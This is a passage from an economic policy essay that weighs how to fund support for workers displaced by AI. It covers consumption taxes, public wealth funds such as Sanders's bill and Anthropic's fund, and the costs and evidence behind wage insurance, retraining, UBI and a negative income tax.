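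A cash-flow tax avoids this problem by letting the investor deduct the whole cost immediately. At a rate of 50%, a $100 data centre cuts her tax bill by $50, so she invests only $50 of her own money. She keeps $5 of the $10 it earns each year, which is still a 10% return on her $50. In effect, the government pays for half of the data centre and receives half of the income.

However, the government has to share losses too. Half of OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 would have been about $6 billion, and Congress seems very unlikely to pay that to an AI company. Without refunds for losses, the tax also falls on the reward for taking risks. If nine AI companies fail and the tenth makes enormous profits, those profits look like rent, but investors may have backed all ten only because they had a chance of earning such profits.

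Companies can also move profits abroad. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect multinationals to avoid capital taxes through tax havens and internal transfers unless countries cooperate. Land, radio spectrum and mineral deposits can't move, so Korinek and Lockwood see a stronger case for taxing income from them as labour's share of income falls. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

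### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood's main recommendation is to rely more on consumption taxes, such as sales tax or the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries charge. Taxes on pay raise less and less as the labour share falls. In their model, the most a government can raise from them is

maximum revenue as a share of GDP = L / (1 + εL)

where L is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax on their pay rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP with a labour share of 60%, 37% with a share of 45%, and under 10% with a share of 10%. Governments collect far less than the ceiling in practice, since reaching it would take tax rates of 77% or more.

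A consumption tax applies to money from any source when someone spends it. If the tax adds 25% to shop prices, the government gets $25 of every $125 people spend. That works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. The tax also doesn't discourage saving. Someone with $125 can buy goods worth $100 before tax today, or save the money at 10% interest and buy goods worth $110 before tax next year. The reward for waiting is 10%, the same as without the tax.

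Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace every other tax in the United States. Raising an extra 1% of GDP would therefore take a rate of about 1.5%.

The usual objection to a consumption tax is that poorer people spend a larger share of their income, and someone who has lost her job would still pay the tax on whatever she buys. If the government shared out the revenue equally, anyone who spent less than the average would get back more than she paid. A government could also tax people on their income minus their savings, with higher rates for bigger spenders.

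For displaced workers, the bigger problem with a consumption tax is delay. An AI investor who earns $1 billion, spends $10 million and reinvests the rest pays the tax on 1% of her income. The government collects the rest of the tax when she or her heirs spend the fortune, perhaps decades after the layoffs. It could borrow against that revenue, but only if lenders believed that no later legislature would abolish the tax.

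### Taxing AI use and computing

Some economists have proposed taxing tokens, the fragments of text, usually shorter than a word, that AI companies often charge for. Others would tax robots or computing power. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, judge these proposals by who pays. A tax on the tokens a household's chatbot uses is a consumption tax, as is a tax on robot deliveries. A tax on owning robots or AI chips instead makes production more expensive, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. They would therefore exempt the AI that businesses use.

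That exemption would leave little to tax at present. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $18.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a 10% tax on all their sales would raise about $7 billion a year, or $21 per US resident. The exemption would reduce that amount because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

AI revenue is growing quickly, but a fixed fee per token would become a much heavier tax as prices drop. A fee of $1 per million tokens is a 10% tax when those tokens cost $10, and a 1,000% tax when they cost 10 cents.

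Even a percentage tax on AI software income may collect a shrinking share of total income in the long run, according to Growiec and colleagues. In their model, producing anything takes both hardware and instructions, and the instructions can come from people or AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions, its owners can copy it onto every available machine. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, so nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other equipment, and the share going to AI software shrinks towards zero.

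They conclude that only taxes on this kind of capital, or wider ownership of it, would permanently reduce inequality in such an economy. Korinek and Lockwood also accept taxes on computing at a very late stage, but warn that such taxes would slow investment before then. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave investors' behaviour out of their model, so it can't measure how much investment would slow.

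Governments could also charge for hardware before anyone builds it. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, countries cap the total number of robots and AI chips, auction permits and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a tax. But the scheme raises money by keeping robots and chips scarce, so it would reduce the growth that is supposed to pay for support.

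Taxing AI according to how much human work it replaces would be harder still. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) designed such a levy in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*. It needs a digital record for every sizeable AI agent and robot, and a ledger that divides the value of each job among workers, software, robots, data and other capital. The tax rate has a base and nine adjustments for factors such as retraining and market power. If a clerk and an AI system settle a claim that neither could have settled alone, the tax bill would depend on how much each contributed, which nobody can say for certain.

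### Owning part of the companies

A shareholder doesn't need to know which profits came from AI, because a share is a claim on all of a company's profits. Korinek and Lockwood also see public shareholdings as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people keep their jobs and keep paying tax. If AI takes over much of the work, the shares are likely to rise in value as revenue from taxes on wages falls short.

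Altman proposed an American Equity Fund along these lines in his 2021 essay. Each year, large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and privately owned land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both values would double in ten years and that the tax would reduce them by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax would then raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults (Altman rounded it to $13,500).

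That is about as much as the federal government collected in all taxes in 2020. The levy would also be a heavy charge on investment. If a company's shares return 7% a year, a 2.5% annual levy takes more than a third of the return. The plan never became law. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund has a similar aim but leaves the financing open.

A much more specific bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to a statement from his Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, gives the threshold as $200 million a year in AI-related sales. Companies that reach it later would owe the tax then. Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become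 law while Republicans controlled Congress.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5% of its value each year:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion
$350 billion ÷ 340 million residents ≈ $1,030 each

The $350 billion is about 1.1% of GDP, so a consumption tax of roughly 1.6% would raise as much. An extra $1,030 would do little for an accountant who had lost a $60,000 salary. But if all of the money went to the 3 million people left jobless by AI in one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, each would get about $117,000. The bill allows the money to be spent on direct payments and services such as healthcare and housing, but doesn't reserve any for displaced workers.

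The fund would also need cash to pay out, and companies that are losing money seldom pay dividends. The fund could sell some of its shares each year instead. If share prices didn't change and the fund received no dividends, selling 5% a year would shrink it by 40% within ten years, and the yearly payment would fall to about $620.

Anthropic has set up its own fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, it said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it had contributed the shares, but did not mention a vote, as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) noted. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half, starting from the listing price. Three such rises could bring the fund to about 11%, with the shares at nearly 3.4 times the listing price.

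Anthropic owns this fund, so the public has no claim on it. The announcement mentions displaced workers and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses, but Anthropic's board will decide where the money goes until the board approves a governance structure. Anthropic may also sell the shares or give them away. The fund resembles what Korinek and Lockwood call a windfall clause, a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional gains, except that the later contributions are optional.

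### Why oil funds are a poor guide

Supporters of public funds often cite Norway and Alaska. Norway's fund, set up in 1990, is worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman. The table shows what each fund could pay if it distributed 5% of its value equally. The last row assumes Anthropic is worth $1 trillion.

| Fund | Value | Value per person | 5% payout per person | Where the money comes from |
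|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Over $2 trillion | $390,000 | $19,500 | Oil and gas |
| Alaska | $89 billion | $120,000 | $6,000 | Oil |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 | Half the shares of large AI companies |
| Anthropic's fund | $50 billion | $147 | $7 | 5% of Anthropic's shares |

Neither existing fund pays its citizens that much. Alaska paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. These payments totaled less than 1% of the fund, and the state spends most of what it withdraws on its budget. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services. Fortune (2026) reported that Texas and New Mexico have used theirs mainly for education.

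Oil suits a public fund because the government can charge for the right to extract it, and an oilfield cannot leave the country. Norway invests its oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world, which protects it if oil loses its value. A fund of AI shares would instead make the payments depend on a single industry, at least until it sold some of those shares and bought shares in other industries.

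Norway built its fund from surplus revenue, whereas the United States runs a deficit. Zuckerman notes that economists on both left and right have warned that an American fund would add to the national debt. If the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.4% and bought shares that returned 7%, it would gain $26 billion a year, or about $76 per resident. It would lose money whenever the shares returned less than 4.4%. Sanders's levy avoids borrowing by taking the shares from their current owners.

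The Trump administration already holds stakes in companies such as Intel and US Steel. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but preferred "pre-distribution" to cash. Pre-distribution means giving people assets in advance, so that they receive the income directly. Elon Musk has promised "every kid in America" a share of SpaceX in 2027, a similar idea on a small scale, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

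### Cheap AI could make the shares worth less

The $7 trillion estimate relies on current share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect. A simple rule for valuing a company is

value = next year's payments to shareholders ÷ (required return − growth of payments)

If Sanders's fund would own half of the AI companies, they must be worth $14 trillion in total. That value would make sense if investors wanted an 8% return and expected the companies to pay out $420 billion next year, growing by 5% a year after that ($420 billion ÷ 0.03). If tougher competition cut the expected growth to 2%, the companies would be worth only $7 trillion ($420 billion ÷ 0.06). The fund would lose half its value before profits had fallen, and the payment would drop to about $515.

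Although the government would have paid nothing for its shares, the public would bear half of any loss in the companies' value because it would own half of their stock. Sanders's office says instead that the companies would bear the losses, rather than the government.

A fund that owned only AI companies would do badly if AI became very cheap, even if the economy did very well. In Jackson and Kanik's competitive economy, where AI companies make no profit, it would receive nothing. A fund that owned many kinds of company would still collect profits that competition moved from AI developers to chip makers, or to insurers that use AI, but no fund can collect gains that reach households as lower prices. Sanders's bill covers data centres, computing equipment and robotics, but not businesses that merely use AI.

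### Investment, definitions and control

A levy on existing shares can't undo investments companies have already made, so in theory an unexpected one-time levy is less harmful than a yearly tax on capital. But investors may fear that the government will repeat it, and Korinek and Lockwood consider such a levy impractical for that reason.

Sanders's bill would affect new companies too, because it would apply to each one that reached the threshold. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $2 billion, which doubles the investors' money overall. If the government takes half of the successful company, the investors only break even. Under a cash-flow tax, the government would have shared the cost of all ten investments.

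Critics quoted by The Center Square said the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Under the bill, a company that moves its headquarters would still owe the tax if it kept its American managers or most of its shareholders. These rules would be less effective against a new rival that started abroad. Once a fund has a company's shares, moving no longer helps the company, because the fund remains an owner.

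The bill also has to define an AI company. Large companies would have 90 days to split off their other businesses, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. It isn't obvious how to divide a company such as Google, which uses AI in its search engine, advertising and email. The threshold is also a problem, because owners would keep all of a company with $199 million in AI sales but lose half of it at $200 million. They might prefer to stop growing the company or divide it in two.

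Under the bill, the shares would also carry votes, which a seven-member commission would use to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's solvency, and these goals can conflict. Delaying an unsafe product might reduce the payment to every voter, and encouraging competition would reduce the value of the shares. A government that relied on AI profits might therefore regulate the companies less strictly.

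If the government held shares without voting rights, it would have less reason to interfere in the companies, but the public would have less say over them. With or without voting rights, politicians would decide how to spend the income from the shares unless the law gave each citizen a fixed portion of it.

### If machines did all the work

The question of who controls the assets would matter much more if people had no work to fall back on. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare proposals for a time when AI and robots could do nearly all jobs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that can do such a wide range of work. They arrange the proposals by how much control citizens would have over the machines:

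- With a UBI, private owners keep the machines and the government pays everyone cash out of taxes.
- With a public wealth fund, the government owns shares for its citizens and can vote at company meetings.
- With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and receives the dividends directly.

A common worry about UBI is that governments might stop paying it, since people who do no work cannot strike to force concessions. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support large numbers of people who don't work, especially the elderly. However, today's pensioners did work, and most other voters expect to become pensioners. Trammell and Ho also consider letting citizens own equipment that they could switch off, which would give them something like the power to strike.

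People could buy shares with their UBI, so it isn't obvious why the government should make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons: some people would save too little, concentrated ownership could give the richest people dangerous political power, and one large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their universal basic capital, or ownership would soon become unequal again.

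A UBI also has to grow with the economy. If it stayed at $10,000 a year while average income rose from $50,000 to $500,000, it would fall from a fifth of the average to a fiftieth. Growiec and colleagues would tie the UBI to capital income, but they expect the owners of capital to lobby against this. Dividends from shares would rise without any new law.

In Korinek and Lockwood's extreme case, where AI systems reinvest most of what they produce, even a consumption tax would raise almost nothing, so the government would have to tax capital. The best rate depends on how patient people are. In the simplest version of the model, it is 4% a year if people value consumption next year 4% less than consumption today.

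Suppose the machines are worth 100 and would grow to 120 within a year. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, so the next payment is about 5.5. If people would rather have more now because they expect to be much richer later, the best rate rises to about 11%. The first payment is then about 13, but later payments grow more slowly. The model assumes that the government can still collect the tax from the AI systems.

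### Countries without AI companies

Many countries could lose jobs to AI without a leading AI company to tax. How much they can collect depends largely on where the customers are. Suppose a call centre in Manila charges an American insurer $10 million a year, and the insurer replaces it with American AI that costs $3 million a year. The Philippines loses $10 million of annual income. The insurer's saving and the AI company's revenue both arise in the United States, so a Philippine tax on AI would collect nothing.

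If a bank in Manila used the same AI to replace its own staff costing $10 million, the $3 million fee would leave the country, but the other $7 million would stay. If the bank kept that as profit, a 25% profit tax would raise $1.75 million. Countries that earn a lot from office work for foreign clients are therefore in a weaker position to tax the gains than countries whose office workers mainly serve local customers.

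Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country may be lower when foreigners own the AI, because none of the country's residents become AI billionaires. But the country as a whole is poorer because the income goes abroad.

Such countries can most easily collect taxes on consumption, land and natural resources. Many already charge VAT on digital services from abroad and could include AI subscriptions. Growiec and colleagues cite International Monetary Fund (IMF) research that supports relying on consumption taxes, which generally harm investment and output less than taxes on capital do. In 2024, IMF staff also advised against special taxes on AI and instead recommended better taxation of capital income and wider social protection.

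Taxing the AI companies' local sales is riskier. Canada dropped its digital services tax, which applied mainly to large American technology companies, in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country that depends on American customers and American AI would have even less bargaining power. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the leading AI nations could promote common rules for taxing digital services, but those nations would also lose the most from sharing the revenue.

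A 2025 report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), *The Next Great Divergence*, warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. It stressed investment in skills, computing and digital infrastructure. Such investment might help a country use AI and create new jobs, but it wouldn't replace the income of someone whose call centre had just closed.

The public-ownership proposals in the United States would mostly leave these people out. Sanders justifies his bill by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", but the bill would pay only people in America. Some writers have proposed a worldwide UBI, which would need either an international body with the power to tax or a lasting agreement among the countries where AI's owners live, and neither exists.

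A country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, once they are on the stock market. Norwegians receive part of foreign companies' profits through their sovereign wealth fund, but Norway had decades of oil revenue to invest. If a country of 100 million people invested $10 billion in AI shares, it would own $100 worth per person, and a 5% annual payout would give each person $5 a year.

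## What would support for displaced workers cost, and must growth come first?

How much a government has to raise depends on what it promises and to how many people. Anthropic (2026) builds its economic policy framework around three cases. In the first, unemployment is about 5% but people change jobs unusually often, and Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts. In the second, unemployment reaches about 10%, and the government would pay unemployment benefit for longer and help people whose benefit had run out. In the third, unemployment passes its historical peaks while the economy produces record output, and a large share of the workforce needs lasting income support.

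The framework doesn't include cost estimates for these measures, but rough ones are easy to calculate. The table assumes a GDP of $32 trillion, a labour force of 170 million and displaced workers who used to earn $60,000. The third case assumes 25% unemployment, roughly the American peak in 1933.

| Annual cost (share of GDP) | 5% unemployment | 10% unemployment | 25% unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
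| Half pay all year for every unemployed person | $255 billion (0.8%) | $510 billion (1.6%) | $1,275 billion (4.0%) |
| Wage insurance | $36 billion (0.1%) | $90 billion (0.3%) | $90 billion (0.3%) |
| Training at the rich-country average | $160 billion (0.5%) | $160 billion (0.5%) | $160 billion (0.5%) |
| Total | $451 billion (1.4%) | $760 billion (2.4%) | $1,525 billion (4.8%) |
| UBI of $15,000, for comparison | $5.1 trillion (16%) | $5.1 trillion (16%) | $5.1 trillion (16%) |

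The figure in the first row is deliberately too high. American unemployment benefits replace about half of a worker's former pay, but states cap the amount and usually stop paying after 26 weeks. Many unemployed people don't qualify, and others never apply.

The wage insurance row follows Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. For workers aged 50 and over, TAA paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $42,000 would get $9,000 a year. The table drops the age limit and assumes 4 million recipients in the first case and 10 million in the others. Litan argues in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* that the United States can afford to insure workers against disruption from AI, and these figures support him.

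The United States spends about 0.1% of GDP on training and employment services. That is less than a fifth of the average among advanced economies, according to Dynan and colleagues, so matching the average would mean spending at least 0.5% of GDP.

The whole support package for 10% unemployment would cost about as much as the US spent on unemployment benefits alone in 2020, while its economy was shrinking. A consumption tax of about 3.6% would pay for it. Transition support therefore doesn't have to wait for growth, at least in a country as rich as the United States.

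It is also doubtful that lasting support must wait for growth, provided the money goes only to people without work. Even with a quarter of the workforce unemployed, half pay for all of them would cost 4% of GDP, assuming machines take over their output. If output fell by a fifth instead, the full package would rise from 4.8% of GDP to about 6%, and the government would be dealing with a depression as well.

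Growth would still make the bill much easier to pay. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* quotes Amodei's prediction of an economy that grows by 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. Half pay for 34 million people would cost about $1 trillion a year. At today's average federal tax rate, two years of such growth would bring in more than that.

The journalist Matt Bruenig makes a similar point about existing welfare states in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026). Most Americans are not working at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, students or carers. Bruenig argues that governments already know how to get income to such people, and that productive technology makes this easier.

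The table omits health insurance, a large cost in the United States. Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to long-term unemployment support, because many families get it through an employer. After a layoff, they can keep the plan only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. According to the health research group KFF, the average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, which would use up nearly all of a $30,000 benefit. Covering 17 million unemployed adults individually, at about $9,300 each, would cost $160 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP.

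### A basic income for everyone

The claim that growth must come first looks strongest for a universal basic income (UBI). Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest. Even so, someone living alone on that payment would be just under the poverty line, and the average Social Security pension is more than one and a half times as large.

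Suppose Congress left tax rates alone and waited for growth to pay for the UBI. With an average federal tax rate of 20.6%, the economy would have to be about 78% larger than today. That would take 12 years at 5% growth or 29 years at 2%, and the government could spend none of the new revenue on anything else. If all the extra income went to owners of capital and the government collected only 15% of it, the economy would have to double.

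But the $5 trillion overstates what the country has to give up, because most of the money would go to people who could pay it back in tax. A negative income tax avoids sending them money and then taxing it back. The government guarantees everyone a minimum income and reduces the payment as earnings rise. If the guarantee is $15,000 and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $15,000, someone earning $10,000 gets a payment of $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000. A UBI of $15,000 combined with an extra 50% tax on the first $30,000 of earnings would leave each of these people with the same income as under the negative income tax.

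Suppose 40 million working-age adults had no income and another 40 million earned $15,000 on average. The first group would receive $600 billion and the second $300 billion, for a total of 2.8% of GDP. This is far below 16% because it leaves out children, pensioners, and people who don't need the money.

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, also favours this design. It compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under different degrees of disruption and recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. An automated evaluation produced the ranking, so it is better read as structured opinion than as evidence that the policy works. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in an essay also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, assess eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up if AI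 developed differently than expected.

A negative income tax has two practical problems. Low earners lose 50 cents of support for each extra dollar they earn, on top of any other tax. Also, a tax office usually learns about income a year late, so an accountant laid off in March might get nothing until after she files her next return.

The United States could in principle fund even the full UBI from today's economy. American governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP in tax, while France and Denmark collect more than two-fifths. An extra 16% of GDP would bring the United States close to them. But those countries spend the money on healthcare, pensions and other services, and an American government that spent it on a UBI would still have to pay for those. Growth could make such a tax increase unnecessary.

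### Do the programmes work?

Support has to help workers as well as be affordable. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier attempts to cushion economic change did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else. The evidence for some programmes is more favourable than this, though it varies a lot.

Wage insurance has some of the best American results. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared laid-off workers just old enough for TAA's wage insurance with those slightly too young. Eligibility raised employment by about 10 percentage points in the first two years, and it raised earnings too. Their earlier work with Theodore Naff found that eligible workers' long-run earnings were similar to those of ineligible workers, which eases the worry that the insurance pushes people into bad jobs.

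The programme may pay for itself. If a worker takes a $42,000 job one month sooner, the government saves about $2,500 in unemployment benefit and collects about $700 in tax. TAA limited wage insurance to $10,000 per person over two years, so the government would break even if recipients returned to work about three months sooner on average. Without the limit, the worker in the example would receive $18,000 and would have to return nearly six months sooner for the government to break even.

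Anthropic accepts the American finding but notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The Canadian trial offered randomly chosen workers 75% of their lost pay for up to two years and barely changed how soon they returned to work. Wage insurance also can't help where no jobs are available, so it suits the first of Anthropic's cases much better than the third.

Retraining has a more mixed record. A 2012 evaluation for the US Department of Labor found that participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) were earning less four years later than a comparison group of similar unemployed people. Meyers and Besanko report in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of those who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for.

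Hyman used a stronger method and found a more favourable result. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers could join TAA, and some investigators were more lenient than others. Because groups were assigned to investigators largely by chance, Hyman could compare workers who differed mainly in whether they got help. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, and he suspects that technology had made the new skills less valuable too. If AI shortens the useful life of skills further, people may have to retrain several times.

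Training aimed at specific industries does better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants, taught them skills local employers wanted and helped with problems such as childcare or transport. They reported in a 2020 working paper that participants' earnings rose by 14% to 39%, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations. But the trials concerned low-wage workers, and the programmes chose people they expected to succeed, so the results may not apply to a 55-year-old accountant who has lost a $60,000 job. Training also depends on employers continuing to want the skill, and it is hard to predict which office skills they will want in five years.

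Cash is simpler, but the usual worry is that recipients will stop working. Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested this in Texas and Illinois with a trial that Sam Altman helped fund. They gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients worked an hour or two less per week than the comparison group and, according to the first results in 2024, earned about $1,500 a year less. A later revision raised the earnings gap to about $2,000.

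Each extra dollar of cash therefore reduced recipients' own earnings by about 13 to 18 cents, and their partners also worked less. This loss is real but moderate, and it would matter less in an economy short of jobs. The money gave recipients income but didn't move them into better jobs. A permanent payment to everyone could affect work differently, since people might plan their lives around it.

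Some people want work as well as money. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income in a future where machines do nearly all paid work. A guaranteed public job was the choice of 39%, and 31% chose a UBI. They also cite an experiment in a refugee camp, in which employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone and two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

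A government doesn't have to wait for growth to create public jobs either. During the Depression, the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of about 50 million. The same share today would be around 10 million jobs. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP, plus the cost of managing them. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit a programme like this better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment than it did in the 1930s.

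### Acting early or waiting

The strongest reason to act early is that job losses may come when public money is short. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research finding that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. Tax revenue also falls that year, so a government that waited for growth before funding support would have less money for it just as more people needed help.

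Support systems also take years to build. In the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment benefits on outdated computer systems, took months to carry out emergency extensions, and made billions of dollars of improper payments. New computers alone wouldn't fix every problem. According to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the think tank Washington Center for Equitable Growth, eligible workers often fail to apply because the rules are confusing and the application is complicated. The United States also no longer has TAA's wage insurance to expand, because workers laid off after June 2022 can't claim it.

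Investment accounts need even more time. Anthropic would extend the government's new accounts for children to adults, starting with young people and workers in exposed occupations. If an account began with $5,000 and earned 7% a year, it would hold about $5,700 after two years and $9,800 after ten. Neither sum would replace a $60,000 salary for more than two months, and Anthropic says the accounts do not cushion near-term job losses.

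The main argument for waiting is that different kinds of disruption need different support. Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme pays part of the wages of workers whose employers cut their hours. It protected jobs in the 2008 financial crisis, when the drop in demand was temporary. If AI had permanently replaced those jobs, it would have paid firms to keep people in jobs that had no future. Anthropic concedes that some of its early measures could make matters worse in a lasting restructuring, because they tie income more closely to employment. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and favors targeted measures over sweeping ones.

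Solon and Gramm fear that large safety nets could leave millions of workers idle. There is some basis for this, since unemployed people search harder when their benefits are about to end. But Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage job search. These findings are compatible. When there are ten applicants for every job, someone who searches harder mostly gets a job that somebody else would have taken, so longer benefits reduce total employment much less than in a boom.

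Uncertainty about how many jobs AI will take is a good reason to delay a UBI, but a poor reason to delay expanding insurance. A $15,000 UBI would cost 16% of GDP however many jobs AI took. Wage insurance and unemployment benefit pay out only when people lose jobs or pay, so expanding them would cost little if AI displaced hardly anyone. People will also keep losing jobs to trade and other technologies, and insurance would help them too. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* likewise calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to enact measures that help workers now.

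One compromise is to pass the law now but have it take effect only under certain economic conditions. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would expand unemployment benefits automatically when layoffs spike. The United States has had a version of this since 1970, but its triggers can activate late and unevenly across states, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

A trigger based on the unemployment rate can miss large job losses. In the most severe scenario by Dynan and colleagues, the number of workers falls by 6%, but two-thirds of that fall comes from people who stop looking for work, whom the official unemployment rate doesn't count. Unemployment would rise only from 4.4% to 6.4%, so a trigger set at 10% would not be met. Anthropic uses unemployment as its main signal but also wants governments to watch workforce participation, wages and the labour share.

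### Borrowing against growth that has not arrived

A government that acts before the growth arrives can raise taxes or borrow. Like a student loan, borrowing against future growth makes sense if the higher income follows. If the United States borrowed the whole cost of the 10% unemployment package for five years, its debt would rise by about 12% of GDP. At an interest rate of 4.4%, the extra interest would be about 0.5% of GDP a year.

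The country could manage that, but it could easily spend the same growth twice. In the mildest AI boom that Dynan and colleagues modelled, debt falls by only about 9 points of GDP over 30 years if public spending keeps pace with the economy. Five years of borrowed support would add 12 points, more than cancelling that fall. If the boom never came, the government would owe those 12 points on top of a debt that CBO already expects to reach 175% of GDP.

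Borrowing for a UBI would be far riskier. Borrowing 16% of GDP a year for five years would add about 80 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio, taking it past 175% about 25 years earlier than projected. Lenders would probably demand higher interest long before the debt reached that level, and a government that had promised a UBI for life couldn't easily end it.

It will also be hard to tell at first whether job losses are temporary or permanent. Anthropic describes deficit spending as the textbook response to a sudden rise in unemployment, because it keeps up demand until jobs return. If the jobs don't return, the spending needs a permanent source of revenue. Anthropic suggests that benefits lasting for years should gradually move towards a common minimum instead of tracking each person's old salary. In the 25% case, lowering everyone's benefit from $30,000 to $15,000 would cut the annual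 cost from 4% of GDP to 2%, but the former accountant would then receive a quarter of her old pay.

If job losses coincided with high inflation or a debt crisis, the government might not be able to borrow at all. For that situation, Anthropic suggests measures that need no new public spending, such as requiring private insurance, changing regulations or moving money within existing budgets.

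## Has economic growth usually raised living standards broadly?

Many people expect AI to make nearly everyone better off because they believe earlier economic growth eventually did. The record in poorer countries mostly supports that belief. The American record since about 1980 is much more mixed, and economists still disagree about how to measure it.

### Do the poorest share in growth?

The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in 1955 that inequality rises when a country starts to industrialise and falls later. Part of his reasoning was arithmetic. Suppose every farm worker earns 100 and every city worker earns 300. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 while everyone farms, peaks at about 0.27 when 37% of people have moved to the cities, and returns to 0 once everybody has. Nobody gets poorer along the way, and inequality eventually falls because the remaining farm workers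 also find city jobs.

Kuznets had long records for only a few countries and described his paper as mostly speculation. Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire reported in 1998 that about nine-tenths of the countries they could test showed no sign of his curve. American inequality also started rising again long after the country had industrialised. Branko Milanovic proposed in 2016 that inequality moves in waves, and that computers helped start the latest rise. So a rich country can't count on inequality falling by itself.

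Dollar and Kraay (2002), in *Growth Is Good for the Poor*, found that when average income rose in 92 countries over four decades, the income of the poorest fifth rose on average in the same proportion as everyone else's. The pattern held across regions, periods, and high and low rates of growth. Dollar, Kleineberg and Kraay (2016), in *Growth still is good for the poor*, found the same for the poorest two-fifths in 121 countries. Dollar wrote in Brookings' *Growth and Income of the Poor* that the poorest fifth's share of income, averaged across countries, rose very slightly in the 2000s.

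This is good evidence against the idea that growth usually bypasses the poor. But equal percentage gains can mean very unequal amounts of money. If an economy grows by 35% and all incomes rise in proportion, a household on $20,000 gains $7,000 and a household on $1 million gains $350,000. If the poorest fifth of people start with 5% of all income, they receive five cents of each extra dollar.

The average also hides countries where the poor fell behind. World Bank economists Yoshida and Feng (2016) compared 94 countries between 2007 and 2012 and found that the poorest two-fifths gained faster than the national average in 56 of them, but not in the other 38. In a 2013 draft of their paper, Dollar and colleagues found that the incomes of the poorest two-fifths grew 1.2 times as fast as the average in Latin America in the 2000s, but only about 0.6 times as fast in Asia in the 1990s and 2000s.

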